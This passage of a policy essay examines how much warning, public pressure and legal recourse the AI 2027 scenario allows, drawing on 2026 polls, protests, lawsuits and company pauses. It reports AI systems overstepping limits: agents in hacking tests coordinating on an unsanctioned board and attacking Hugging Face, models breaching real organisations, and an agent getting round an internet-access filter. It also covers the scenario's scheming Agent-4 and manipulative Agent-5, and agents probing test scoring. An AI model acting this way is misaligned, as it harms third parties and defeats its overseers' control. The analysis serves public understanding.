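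The AI Futures Project accepted that all three effects are real and important, but said that in AI 2027 most development takes place before AI spreads much further than it already has. Leicht had expected this answer. Companies are betting enormous sums on predictions about AI, and governments are betting their political support. As the sums grow, he argued, both will demand proof in the form of fast and successful deployment. A company that kept its AI secret would therefore struggle to raise money, but deploying it would bring it into people's workplaces and lives, where it could provoke a backlash.

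The AI Futures Project replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year. Investors are so eager that they valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, at $30 billion. Private demonstrations should be enough to keep an AI company funded for a year, even if it can't keep its progress completely secret.

Safe Superintelligence is weak evidence for this. Investors were betting on a small company, while AI 2027 puts the cost of OpenBrain's computing hardware at $200 billion in 2026. OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue that year, almost enough to cover its $40 billion computing bill, so investors wouldn't have to fund it alone. But the revenue comes from products that the public uses, which is Leicht's point. OpenBrain could probably rely on revenue from its older products for a year, but doing so for three or four years would be much harder, with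 competitors selling better ones.

In the scenario, OpenBrain launches Agent-3-mini in July because its American competitors have released systems approaching its own. Max Harms, another critic whom the AI Futures Project answered, thought that companies would release models at about the level of Agent-3 instead of hiding them. The scenario partly matches his view. OpenBrain releases a weaker version of Agent-3 four months after building the full one, but keeps Agent-4 secret.

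Leicht may also be too optimistic about governments. A private demonstration can convince a president before the technology is widely used in offices, as officials in AI 2027 are convinced when they see what Agent-2 can do in cyberwarfare. His objection better explains why investors would eventually lose patience than why a White House would.

### How many months the public has

In AI 2027, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, the New York Times reveals Agent-4 in October, and superintelligence arrives in December. This gives the public five months' notice of the general danger but only two months' notice of Agent-4. Almost no bill or lawsuit could get from start to finish in two months.

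But the AI Futures Project thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. If the whole period stretches or shrinks evenly, the notice changes as follows.

| What the public learns | Notice in AI 2027 | Five times slower | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain has AGI | 5 months | 25 months | 1 month |
| Agent-4 may be working against its makers | 2 months | 10 months | About 12 days |

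At the slow end, if the slower pace begins in January 2027, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2029, the leak causes a major scandal in October 2030, and superintelligence arrives in August 2031. Americans elect a new House of Representatives and a third of the Senate in November 2030, within weeks of the leak. The new Congress then has about seven months to act before superintelligence arrives. In the original story, the next federal election comes in November 2028, almost a year too late.

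This weakens the reply to Leicht even more. The AI Futures Project argued that demonstrations could keep investors happy for about a year, but at a fifth of the speed, the demonstrations would have to do so for about five. OpenBrain would also have to keep its best systems secret for much longer. Agent-4 appears in September and leaks in October, so one month of secrecy would become five, giving worried employees more chances to talk to a reporter.

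It would also weaken the case for racing. In October 2027, the main argument against shelving Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If China slowed down by the same factor, it would be ten months behind, and OpenBrain could stop for six months and still be ahead. China might not slow down as much, since a slower race gives its spies more time to steal and its engineers more time to catch up.

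The authors considered five times slower the limit of what was plausible, so 25 months is too long to use as the best estimate. At half the scenario's speed, the public gets ten months and four months, which is enough for hearings and perhaps an emergency law, but not much else. At the fast end, it gets no useful warning. The speed argument therefore depends on the forecast of how long the intelligence explosion takes. It is strong if the explosion takes a year and weak if it takes five, and the authors considered both possible.

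How much warning institutions get also depends on when people start paying attention. Counting from July 2027 assumes that nobody can usefully act before OpenBrain uses the word AGI. In the scenario, people are already marching in Washington in late 2026, about a year before superintelligence, and OpenBrain has been building the world's largest data centres since 2025. A legislature could regulate training runs or data centres without knowing about Agent-4, but it would have to act on a forecast, which legislatures rarely do.

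### Why the explosion might take longer

AI 2027 estimated that people without AI help would need about a century to reach full superintelligence, while AI would get there in about a year. Steve Newman doubted that one year was realistic because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a job can go when only part of it speeds up. If 5% of the work still takes as long as before, the whole job can't go more than 20 times faster, even if the rest takes no time at all. For a hundredfold speedup, no more than 1% of the work can stay at the old pace. Newman thought that at least one part of the research would hold up the rest.

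The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that hard-to-automate tasks stop being a problem once AI is better than the best human researchers at all of them, since it can do whatever they could have done. Computing power can still limit progress, because researchers of any intelligence need it to run experiments. Greenblatt suspected that AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run, and no mistakes in running them, could get over 100 times more out of the same machines. He based this figure partly on a guess that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as the median one, and then extrapolated beyond the best, which is weak support for so large an estimate.

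AI 2027 does allow for this bottleneck. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress. The disagreement is about how much more progress the AIs can get from the same hardware. Each bottleneck that the scenario underestimates would give the public more time to react.

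### How quickly outsiders found out in 2026

Events in 2026 provide a partial test of whether a company can hide dangerous behaviour. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

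Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That was quick for a corporate scandal, but it would have used up most of the two months between the leak about Agent-4 and superintelligence.

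Outsiders found out so soon because one of them was the victim. In AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't attack anybody before the leak. The evidence against it consists of odd test results and readings of its internal activity, which only OpenBrain's staff can see. If the staff had kept quiet, no other company would have noticed anything wrong.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to emerge. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the public learned about the earliest of them roughly three months late, whether Anthropic had known for months or had only just found out.

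All these break-ins are a problem for the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, because the systems were being tested, not sold. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with internet access is effectively a deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the damage. That seems right, but it means institutions need to intervene inside the laboratory, where they have the least access.

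### The companies' pauses

On 18 August, after the July attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, a step that OpenBrain's leaders refuse to take in the race ending. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

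A longer interruption followed in September. An agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

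The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that competition doesn't make pausing impossible, at least for a few weeks. AI 2027 is too pessimistic about this, or about companies that have just been embarrassed. It is harder to credit the public with the pauses. The companies decided what to stop and for how long, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Fear of a public reaction may have influenced them, but no court or legislature ordered the pauses or could have prevented the companies from ending them.

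Cancelling a release can also make secrecy worse. A real company that withholds a risky model for good reasons but keeps using it internally creates the same gap between what it has and what voters have seen as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. OpenAI's September pause did restrict internal use, but a future pause might not.

### Whether AI research is accelerating by itself

The public runs out of time to react only if AI progress keeps speeding itself up. AI that makes researchers faster isn't enough, because research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose each new generation of AI takes twice as much research work as the one before. If each generation also doubles the speed of research, new ones keep arriving at the same intervals. If each triples it, a generation that took six months is followed by one that takes four, then one that takes less than three. If each raises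 it by only 50%, the intervals get longer.

Even a runaway acceleration would eventually hit limits. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the cost of training a particular kind of AI has been halving every year, and AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of possible improvements. Ten halvings, which would have taken ten years at the old rate, would take about five weeks, and a legislature could be in recess for all of them.

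Measurements from 2026 conflict. Earlier in the debate, the AI 2027 authors put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, published the objection that the most important number was much lower. By the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up its own development only 17% as much as they had predicted for that point. But their November 2026 estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic was much higher than their model had led them to expect. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a short time, or the estimates are very unreliable, or both.

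Anthropic said in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results they judged. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that AI is better at carrying out experiments than at interpreting the results.

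A broader measure showed no recent acceleration by September. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. The best score had been rising fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, which is faster than before 2024. Such an index includes only models that outsiders can test, so it could miss an acceleration that had begun inside a company a few months earlier.

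With an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up in research, the intervals between improvements could still be shrinking, staying the same or growing. Determining which would require several such estimates from the same company over time. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a senator who wanted to know how many months were left would have to rely on METR and Anthropic itself.

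## Public opinion and protest: how disapproval could become pressure

A public that disapproves but doesn't act could waste even ten months of warning. AI 2027 skips the steps between the public's anger and the Oversight Committee's vote. Sociologists have a fairly standard account of those steps, and polls and protests give some idea of how far along them people are.

### From grievance to movement

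*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this account to AI. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people respond to what they believe a technology is doing, and that the belief can have real effects even when it is false. If customers wrongly think their bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Layoffs could work in a similar way. A company might cut staff because its managers made bad decisions, but if the workers blame AI, they will oppose AI.

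To act together, people also need a frame, a shared story about what is wrong, who is responsible and what to do about it. A frame turns "my employer has stopped hiring" into "these companies are taking our work, and we should stop them". Even a good frame achieves little without organisations, money and a political opening. Jedlička uses Marxism as an example. Marx described a conflict between workers and owners, and organised movements acted on his description. Their opponents, from social democrats to fascists, developed rival ideologies.

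Jedlička expects AI to produce opposing camps too. The "AI-loyalists" would include AI entrepreneurs, their employees and the many suppliers whose income depends on the industry's growth. Their opponents would be people who have lost work or control over their lives, and who organise against AI if nobody compensates or protects them. The conflict may eventually become strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. He calls this a "social singularity". It can happen before AGI exists, because the expectation of AGI is enough to trigger it.

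This matters for the speed argument because people who act on expectations don't have to wait for a leak. They could start years earlier, in response to a forecast. If enough of them did, the forecast would help prevent what it predicted.

Jedlička mainly criticises Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, not AI 2027, so anyone who cites him against AI 2027 has to make most of the argument themselves. He objects that the feedback in both accounts only makes the danger worse, and that both reduce people to "relatively static onlookers". He groups AI 2027 with older stories of sudden catastrophe. When he discusses it, he praises its depiction of an arms race between the United States and China, and says such a scenario may be closer to reality than a uniform global slide.

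His steps still help to show what AI 2027 leaves out. In the AI Futures Project's story, people already have an interpretation, that AI is a plot to steal their jobs. The leak then provides a frame with the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The tech industry and the intelligence agencies mobilise against them at once, insisting that AGI is inevitable and America has to get there first. But no organisation turns the public's anger into a demand. Legislators want to stop AI because of job loss, misalignment or dangerous capabilities, and nobody gets them to agree on a bill. A movement with several grievances and no organisation could well fade by Christmas, so his account makes the race ending a little more believable, though AI 2027 doesn't offer this explanation.

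Jedlička is less convincing against Kulveit and colleagues' argument that resistance will lose its force as AI replaces people. He answers with examples of past revolts, which show that people resist, but Kulveit and colleagues could accept that. To refute them, he would need to show that people will organise while governments still depend on them. He admits that his mechanisms might take decades, and that disempowerment could go on for a long time before a revolt suddenly interrupted it.

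### The Luddites lost

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička takes both episodes as evidence that people won't slide into a society ruled by technology without at least trying to revolt.

The Luddite and Swing revolts support that limited claim, but both failed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, soldiers and courts suppressed the Luddites, and the mills kept mechanising. Courts transported hundreds of Swing rioters to Australia. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and elsewhere warns that a suppressed upheaval can strengthen the existing order. The Luddites understood what was happening, had a firm view and acted on it at great personal risk, but they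 still count as passive in the sense that matters for AI 2027 because they didn't change the outcome.

His examples also include only technologies that provoked revolts, not the ones that spread with little more than grumbling. That makes it hard to tell how likely a revolt against AI is, let alone a successful one.

Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. The AI Futures Project was less hopeful about resistance from well-placed people. In a footnote to the race ending, some of those with access to Agent-5 refuse to use it. Others call them luddites if they refuse on principle and dinosaurs if they can't be bothered. Both groups lose out to rivals who accept Agent-5's help.

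### The 4% forecast and the 20% forecast

Critics have also disagreed about how worried people would be. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought that AI 2027 underestimated how unhappy the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. In its reply, the AI Futures Project stood by its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. Gallup doesn't give people a list of problems, so they have to think of AI themselves.

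The AI Futures Project gave two reasons for expecting AI to score low in Gallup's poll. AI's scariest capabilities would stay secret, and the poll's numbers are hard to move even on subjects that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and the project doubted that an autonomous AI hacker would cause more than four times as much concern.

Yet in the scenario itself, AI gets 20% in October 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland confirm in a footnote that they mean the same poll. The most likely way to reconcile the two forecasts is that 4% describes the months before the leak, although Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say so in their reply. It is unlikely to be an average for the year, because if AI got 20% in each of the last three months, the average would be 5% even if nobody had mentioned AI before October.

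On that reading, the authors and Philip disagreed less than it seemed. The authors expected little public concern until people found out, and a great deal afterward. Philip's objection then depends on whether people would learn about hacker AIs earlier than the authors thought. They did, in July 2026, because of the attack on Hugging Face, which weakens the argument from secrecy.

The argument about Gallup's poll has held up much better. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that AI does not appear on Gallup's latest list of important problems. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus noted that all technology issues together got less than 0.5%. The AI Futures Project's August grading also found no progress on salience, but it probably came too soon after the attack on Hugging Face to measure the attack's effect.

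Those users also listed recent scores for some of the biggest issues, with immigration at 14%, inflation at 9% and democracy at 5%. Even at 4%, AI would rank just below democracy, and at 20% it would be well ahead of immigration.

A rise to 4% would also be large enough to measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points for answers that about half the sample gives. In a survey of the same design, the margin for an answer that only 4% give would be about 1.4 points, so a jump from under 0.5% would be hard to mistake for noise.

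Forecasters expect public concern about AI to rise, though by less than they used to. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) asks how many people will name either subject as the top problem in January 2028. The estimate was 19.3% in August 2025, very close to the scenario's figure for October 2027. By July 2026 it had fallen to 11.7%, which would still be more than twenty times the current level. McGuire goes further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, because disruption will arrive sooner than most people think and AI is already deeply unpopular. His prediction matches the slowdown ending, in which AI is voters' top concern by March 2028.

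The public could have influence even if the score were low. In 2022, when only a few per cent of Americans named the environment as the top problem, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law. Organised groups had worked on climate for decades, and many had allies in the governing party. But the public in AI 2027 doesn't have years to organise.

### Harms's opposite objection

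Max Harms thought that AI 2027 made the public too hostile. In his view, people won't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and AI companies will be more popular than OpenBrain is in the story.

The AI Futures Project responded to the point about popularity by noting that OpenAI's approval rating was already −24 in the spring of 2025, and it expected the rating to fall further as people lost their jobs. OpenBrain's −35 in July 2027 therefore requires a drop of only 11 points in just over two years.

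They didn't answer the point about seriousness, perhaps because they half agree with it. In their scenario, most academics, politicians, officials and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress in May 2027, partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that people's sense of what is normal usually shifts just fast enough to stay ahead of the technology. They expect important people to keep dismissing wilder predictions even when a data centre contains the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

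Harms disagrees with AI 2027 about October. In that scenario, a newspaper story about a secret system makes people treat AI as an emergency, which a year of visible progress had not done. Harms doubted that even direct experience would have that effect. A leak might alarm people more than experience does, because it gives them somebody to blame, while experience mostly gives them a useful app. But newspapers have published plenty of warnings about AI from insiders, and AI still doesn't appear on Gallup's list.

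### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

So far, polls support the authors' claim about dislike and Harms's claim about seriousness. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Attitudes had been improving for the previous two years. Nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to create more. Just 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

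Gallup (2026) found the sharpest change among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, although familiarity with AI also increased in every age group. Gallup's research with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures also found that young adults had become more negative about AI even though they were using it.

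Young people are using AI but have so far soured on it, which is a problem for the later parts of AI 2027, where people warm to AI by using it. In the scenario, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend in July 2027, and most of them are young. Young people today could still change their minds, since current products are much less capable and charming than Agent-5.

Jedlička allows that people might defend AI or resist it. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, in which children quickly bonded with robots in their homes and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away, although the robots couldn't speak. People who grow up with such attachments might defend AI. But psychologists describe "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. An AI that gives constant advice could provoke that urge even if the advice is good.

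The statistician Nate Silver raised a related doubt about AI's powers of persuasion on his podcast with the writer Maria Konnikova. Both play poker, and Silver argued that good players learn not to let opponents manipulate them. Konnikova replied that this is easier in poker, where everybody knows who the opponents are, than in ordinary life, where people have to stay open to real offers of cooperation. Her reply is a good fit for the race ending, because Agent-5 presents itself as an ally.

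Hostile opinions of AI matter less if people care more about other issues. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, ran online surveys on what Americans think of AI and how important they consider it. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues among 8,559 people surveyed in late January, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Yet 57% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, and 69% expected an AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, compared with 17% who expected it to be mostly beneficial.

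A politician has good reason to pay more attention to the ranking. Suppose that 60% of voters want to pause AI, but only one in twenty of them would change their vote over it. Another 20% oppose a pause, and one in five of those would change their vote because their jobs or investments depend on AI. Supporting the pause would gain the votes of 3% of the electorate and lose those of 4%, so the smaller group would prevail without persuading anybody. The White House in AI 2027 may be making a similar calculation when it responds to deep unpopularity with job training.

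Question wording makes attitudes harder to measure. In May 2026, the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies reminded respondents to its *Focus Poll* (2026) of an AI executive's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. It then asked how this made them feel about AI, and 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. It's a little surprising that the figure wasn't higher after that introduction. The result is weak evidence of what people think when they haven't just heard a frightening warning, but it does suggest how they might respond to a campaign that repeated it.

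Policy questions have the same problem. In June, the AIPI (2026), an advocacy group that commissions polls on AI, introduced one question by explaining that government experts had been testing the most advanced systems with the companies' cooperation. Many people need such an explanation to answer, but after reading it they know more than the average voter.

The same caution applies to polls about the pause on AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed. Pollsters have to describe the proposal to people who may never have heard of it, and respondents can agree with the description without giving anything up. Members of Congress would learn more from how many respondents would vote against an incumbent who opposed the pause. The proposal does at least give organisers a specific demand, which the angry public in AI 2027 lacks.

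### The size of the crowds

A march against AI in London drew up to 500 people, about a twentieth of the 10,000 who protest in Washington in AI 2027's scenario for late 2026. Comparing different cities is rough, but it again suggests that AI 2027 overestimated how much people would care by now. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, but accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. Even the 10,000 protesters in AI 2027 would be only about one in 33,000 Americans.

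Small protests are a poor guide to whether large ones will follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, explained why with a simple model. In it, 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs to see one other person there, the third needs to see two, and so on. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 have joined. But if the second person needs to see two others, and everyone else stays the same, the protest never grows beyond the first person.

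A pollster would find almost no difference between these two groups. Real people's thresholds aren't so neatly ordered, but the model shows how two countries with the same opinions could have a mass movement in one and a lone protester in the other. A leak or a wave of layoffs could change enough people's thresholds to set off a large protest, or it could still leave the next person waiting for someone else to act first.

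The model also explains why organisers spend so much effort on small events. A march of 500 does no real harm to an AI company, but it shows hesitant people that others have already turned up. To get leverage, a movement still has to turn attendance into something officials or companies fear, such as lost votes. Campaigns against local data centres can hurt companies more directly by delaying construction.

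### Activists and forecasters

Groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI, object to stories about powerless publics for a different reason. They recruit volunteers to contact politicians and join protests. For a volunteer, whether the public acts is partly their own decision, and learning that most people probably won't march does little to help them decide whether to go.

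A forecast can influence whether people protest. If readers conclude from AI 2027 that public anger will fail, some of them will stay at home, making failure more likely. Depositors do the same when they withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail. Activists therefore have a reason to object to the story even if its estimate of the odds is correct.

Forecasters can fairly reply that they have to predict what millions of people will do, and that one reader's determination hardly changes the estimate. Calling public pressure a choice doesn't show that enough people will choose it. Each volunteer faces the same difficulty, because they can't control other people's choices either. Granovetter's model slightly strengthens the activists' case, since one extra person at the right moment can matter a great deal, but nobody knows in advance which moment that is.

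AI 2027 wasn't meant to discourage anybody. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. They say they are "emphatically" not doing this, and hope that the events they depict won't happen. In the introduction, the AI Futures Project says it wants to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a better future. If that conversation led to a pause, AI 2027 would have succeeded as a warning even though its forecast was wrong.

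Still, readers looking for a way to act won't find much in the story. The people who matter most in October are a whistleblower inside OpenBrain and the members of a committee, and few readers could take on either role.

Some readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought the AI Futures Project's behaviour didn't match the danger it described in AI 2027. One found it "bonkers" to treat online question-and-answer sessions and interviews with the New York Times as an adequate response. By then the thread had drifted into whether a movement against AI needed a militant wing, and another reader asked why anybody at the AI Futures Project should become a part-time terrorist. That reader was right to reject the idea. Violence would also give AI's defenders an easy way to discredit the rest of the movement. But there is a lot of ordinary politics between violence and giving interviews,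 and the complaint about interviews is fair if the project wants the public to change the outcome.

They have since moved closer to politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander presents a later scenario that starts from much the same position as AI 2027 and continues to 2040. In it, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to get in its way. As Alexander remembers it, Kokotajlo wanted to publish it partly to set a "floor", so that when a politician suggests banning data centres, or weakening safety rules in order to compete, people would have a worked-out alternative to compare it with.

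Plan A could be useful to campaigners, who often find it easier to say what they oppose than what should replace it. But in that scenario, America starts with extra "foresight and determination". PauseAI and similar groups would have to create both in a country where the public ranks AI 29th among issues.

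## Courts, legislatures and local permits in the United States

Some legal pressure doesn't need a mass movement. A few authors with a good copyright claim can sue an AI company, and a town council can refuse it a building permit. But a judge can act only against conduct that some law covers. The conduct that matters most in AI 2027 is research inside OpenBrain, and few laws covered that kind of research when the scenario came out.

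The legal options differ in who can use them and how quickly they work. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, while damages are money for harm that has already happened. The times in the table are rough and assume the company contests the action.

| Channel | Who can start it | How long it takes | What it can stop | How a company or president could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
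| Injunction | Somebody with a concrete injury, or a state attorney general | Days to months, then appeals | Any conduct the judge names, in principle including research | Appeal, settle or plead national security |
| Damages | People or firms that suffered a loss | Often two years or more | Nothing directly, but they make the conduct expensive | Pay |
| Statute with audits or penalties | Legislators, then a regulator or attorney general | Often a year to pass and another to take effect | Whatever the text covers | Weaken the bill, override it with federal law or pay the fine |
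| Agency inquiry | The agency's leaders | Months to years | Little at first, though it can end in penalties or a binding order | Cooperate slowly, or have the president lean on the agency |
| Permit or grid connection | Councils, state agencies, utilities | Days to months | Construction or power at one site | Build elsewhere or generate power on site |

### The takeover of OpenBrain's rivals

AI 2027 contains very little law. Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027, but the scenario never describes what comes of them, and no judge rules on anything OpenBrain or the President does.

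The biggest legal question in the story is whether the President can take other companies' computers. In August 2027, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted, but adds that perhaps they could be brought in and "bought off". In the slowdown ending, the executives accept token payments, don't sue, and join OpenBrain's new leadership.

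People other than chief executives could also sue. Shareholders would probably sue directors who gave away billions of dollars' worth of equipment for a token payment, and customers could sue over the loss of services they had contracts for. Many of these people could only claim money afterwards, but one injunction would be enough to delay the transfer.

The Supreme Court once stopped a president from doing something similar. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Court ruled against him on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The ruling came 55 days after the order, roughly the time between the leak about Agent-4 and superintelligence in AI 2027. No statute authorised Truman's seizure, whereas the scenario's President would rely on the Defense Production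 Act. But Congress let that Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Act now mostly lets a president put government orders first and allocate materials and services, and a judge might not accept that this covers handing one company's data centres to another.

So courts aren't always too slow, although AI 2027 assumes they are. But the steel companies had unusual advantages: they knew about the seizure at once, had an obvious loss, and could afford excellent lawyers. Somebody who reads about Agent-4 in the New York Times has only the newspaper's report as evidence. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to, and fear that an AI might someday take over probably wouldn't qualify.

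At the federal level, the lack of law in AI 2027 looks more like a debatable judgement about executive power than an oversight. AI 2027 considers lawsuits, expects the President to get round them by making a deal, and includes that deal in its plot.

In AI 2027, no shareholder, state attorney general or town council gets in OpenBrain's way. AI 2027 mentions that the White House could pre-empt state legislation for OpenBrain, but a president can't cancel a state law alone. Pre-emption takes an act of Congress, or a federal regulation that an existing act allows. By October 2027 in the scenario, many members of Congress want to stop AI, so they seem unlikely to pass such an act.

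### What a lawsuit can stop

The largest copyright settlement in American history shows how much pressure a lawsuit can put on an AI company, and how the company can relieve it by settling. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, accusing it of downloading their books and hundreds of thousands of others from pirate libraries (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI on books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then faced a trial in December over more than 7 million pirated books. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

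Damages on that scale could have bankrupted Anthropic, which settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, around two years after the authors sued. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files covered by the agreement, but Alsup's ruling allows it to train on books it buys.

The authors had leverage and exchanged it for money. This was sensible, since they wanted payment for their books and had no particular reason to want slower AI research. Anthropic paid less than 0.2% of the $900 billion at which investors valued it by June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A public that hopes lawsuits will slow AI down is relying on plaintiffs who mostly have other goals.

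Copyright could still cause AI companies more trouble. Some 350 authors opted out of the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and some hope to win much more on their own. Music publishers want $3 billion from Anthropic in a separate case. Because of the settlement, no higher court will review Alsup's ruling, as Thubron notes, so other judges remain free to decide that training isn't fair use. An injunction against training on unlicensed work would directly restrict how a company trains its models, which damages don't do.

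Even this might come too late to matter much in AI 2027. By January 2027, OpenBrain is improving Agent-2 with huge amounts of AI-generated data and paying billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks. It would still need ordinary text for the first stage of training, but each new source of its own data makes it less vulnerable to lawsuits from authors.

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without showing personal harm. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in mid-2026. Eight others sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Most states elect their attorneys general, who can gain from public anger, so one would expect to see them in AI 2027 after the leak. But a consumer protection case is easiest to bring over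 a product that consumers use or a claim that the company made to them, and nobody outside OpenBrain uses Agent-4.

The quickest remedy would be a preliminary injunction, which a judge can issue before a trial. The plaintiff usually has to show that they will probably win and that they would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Human extinction would meet the second condition, but the first would be hard to meet because no federal law forbids companies from building dangerous AI.

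### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The AI Futures Project also expected courts to defer to the President. A 2026 dispute tests this, although the party seeking protection was an AI company. The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025 and later demanded that they be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, the Secretary of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

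Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck one down and found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, whatever its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

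The evidence on deference is therefore mixed and may change again. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

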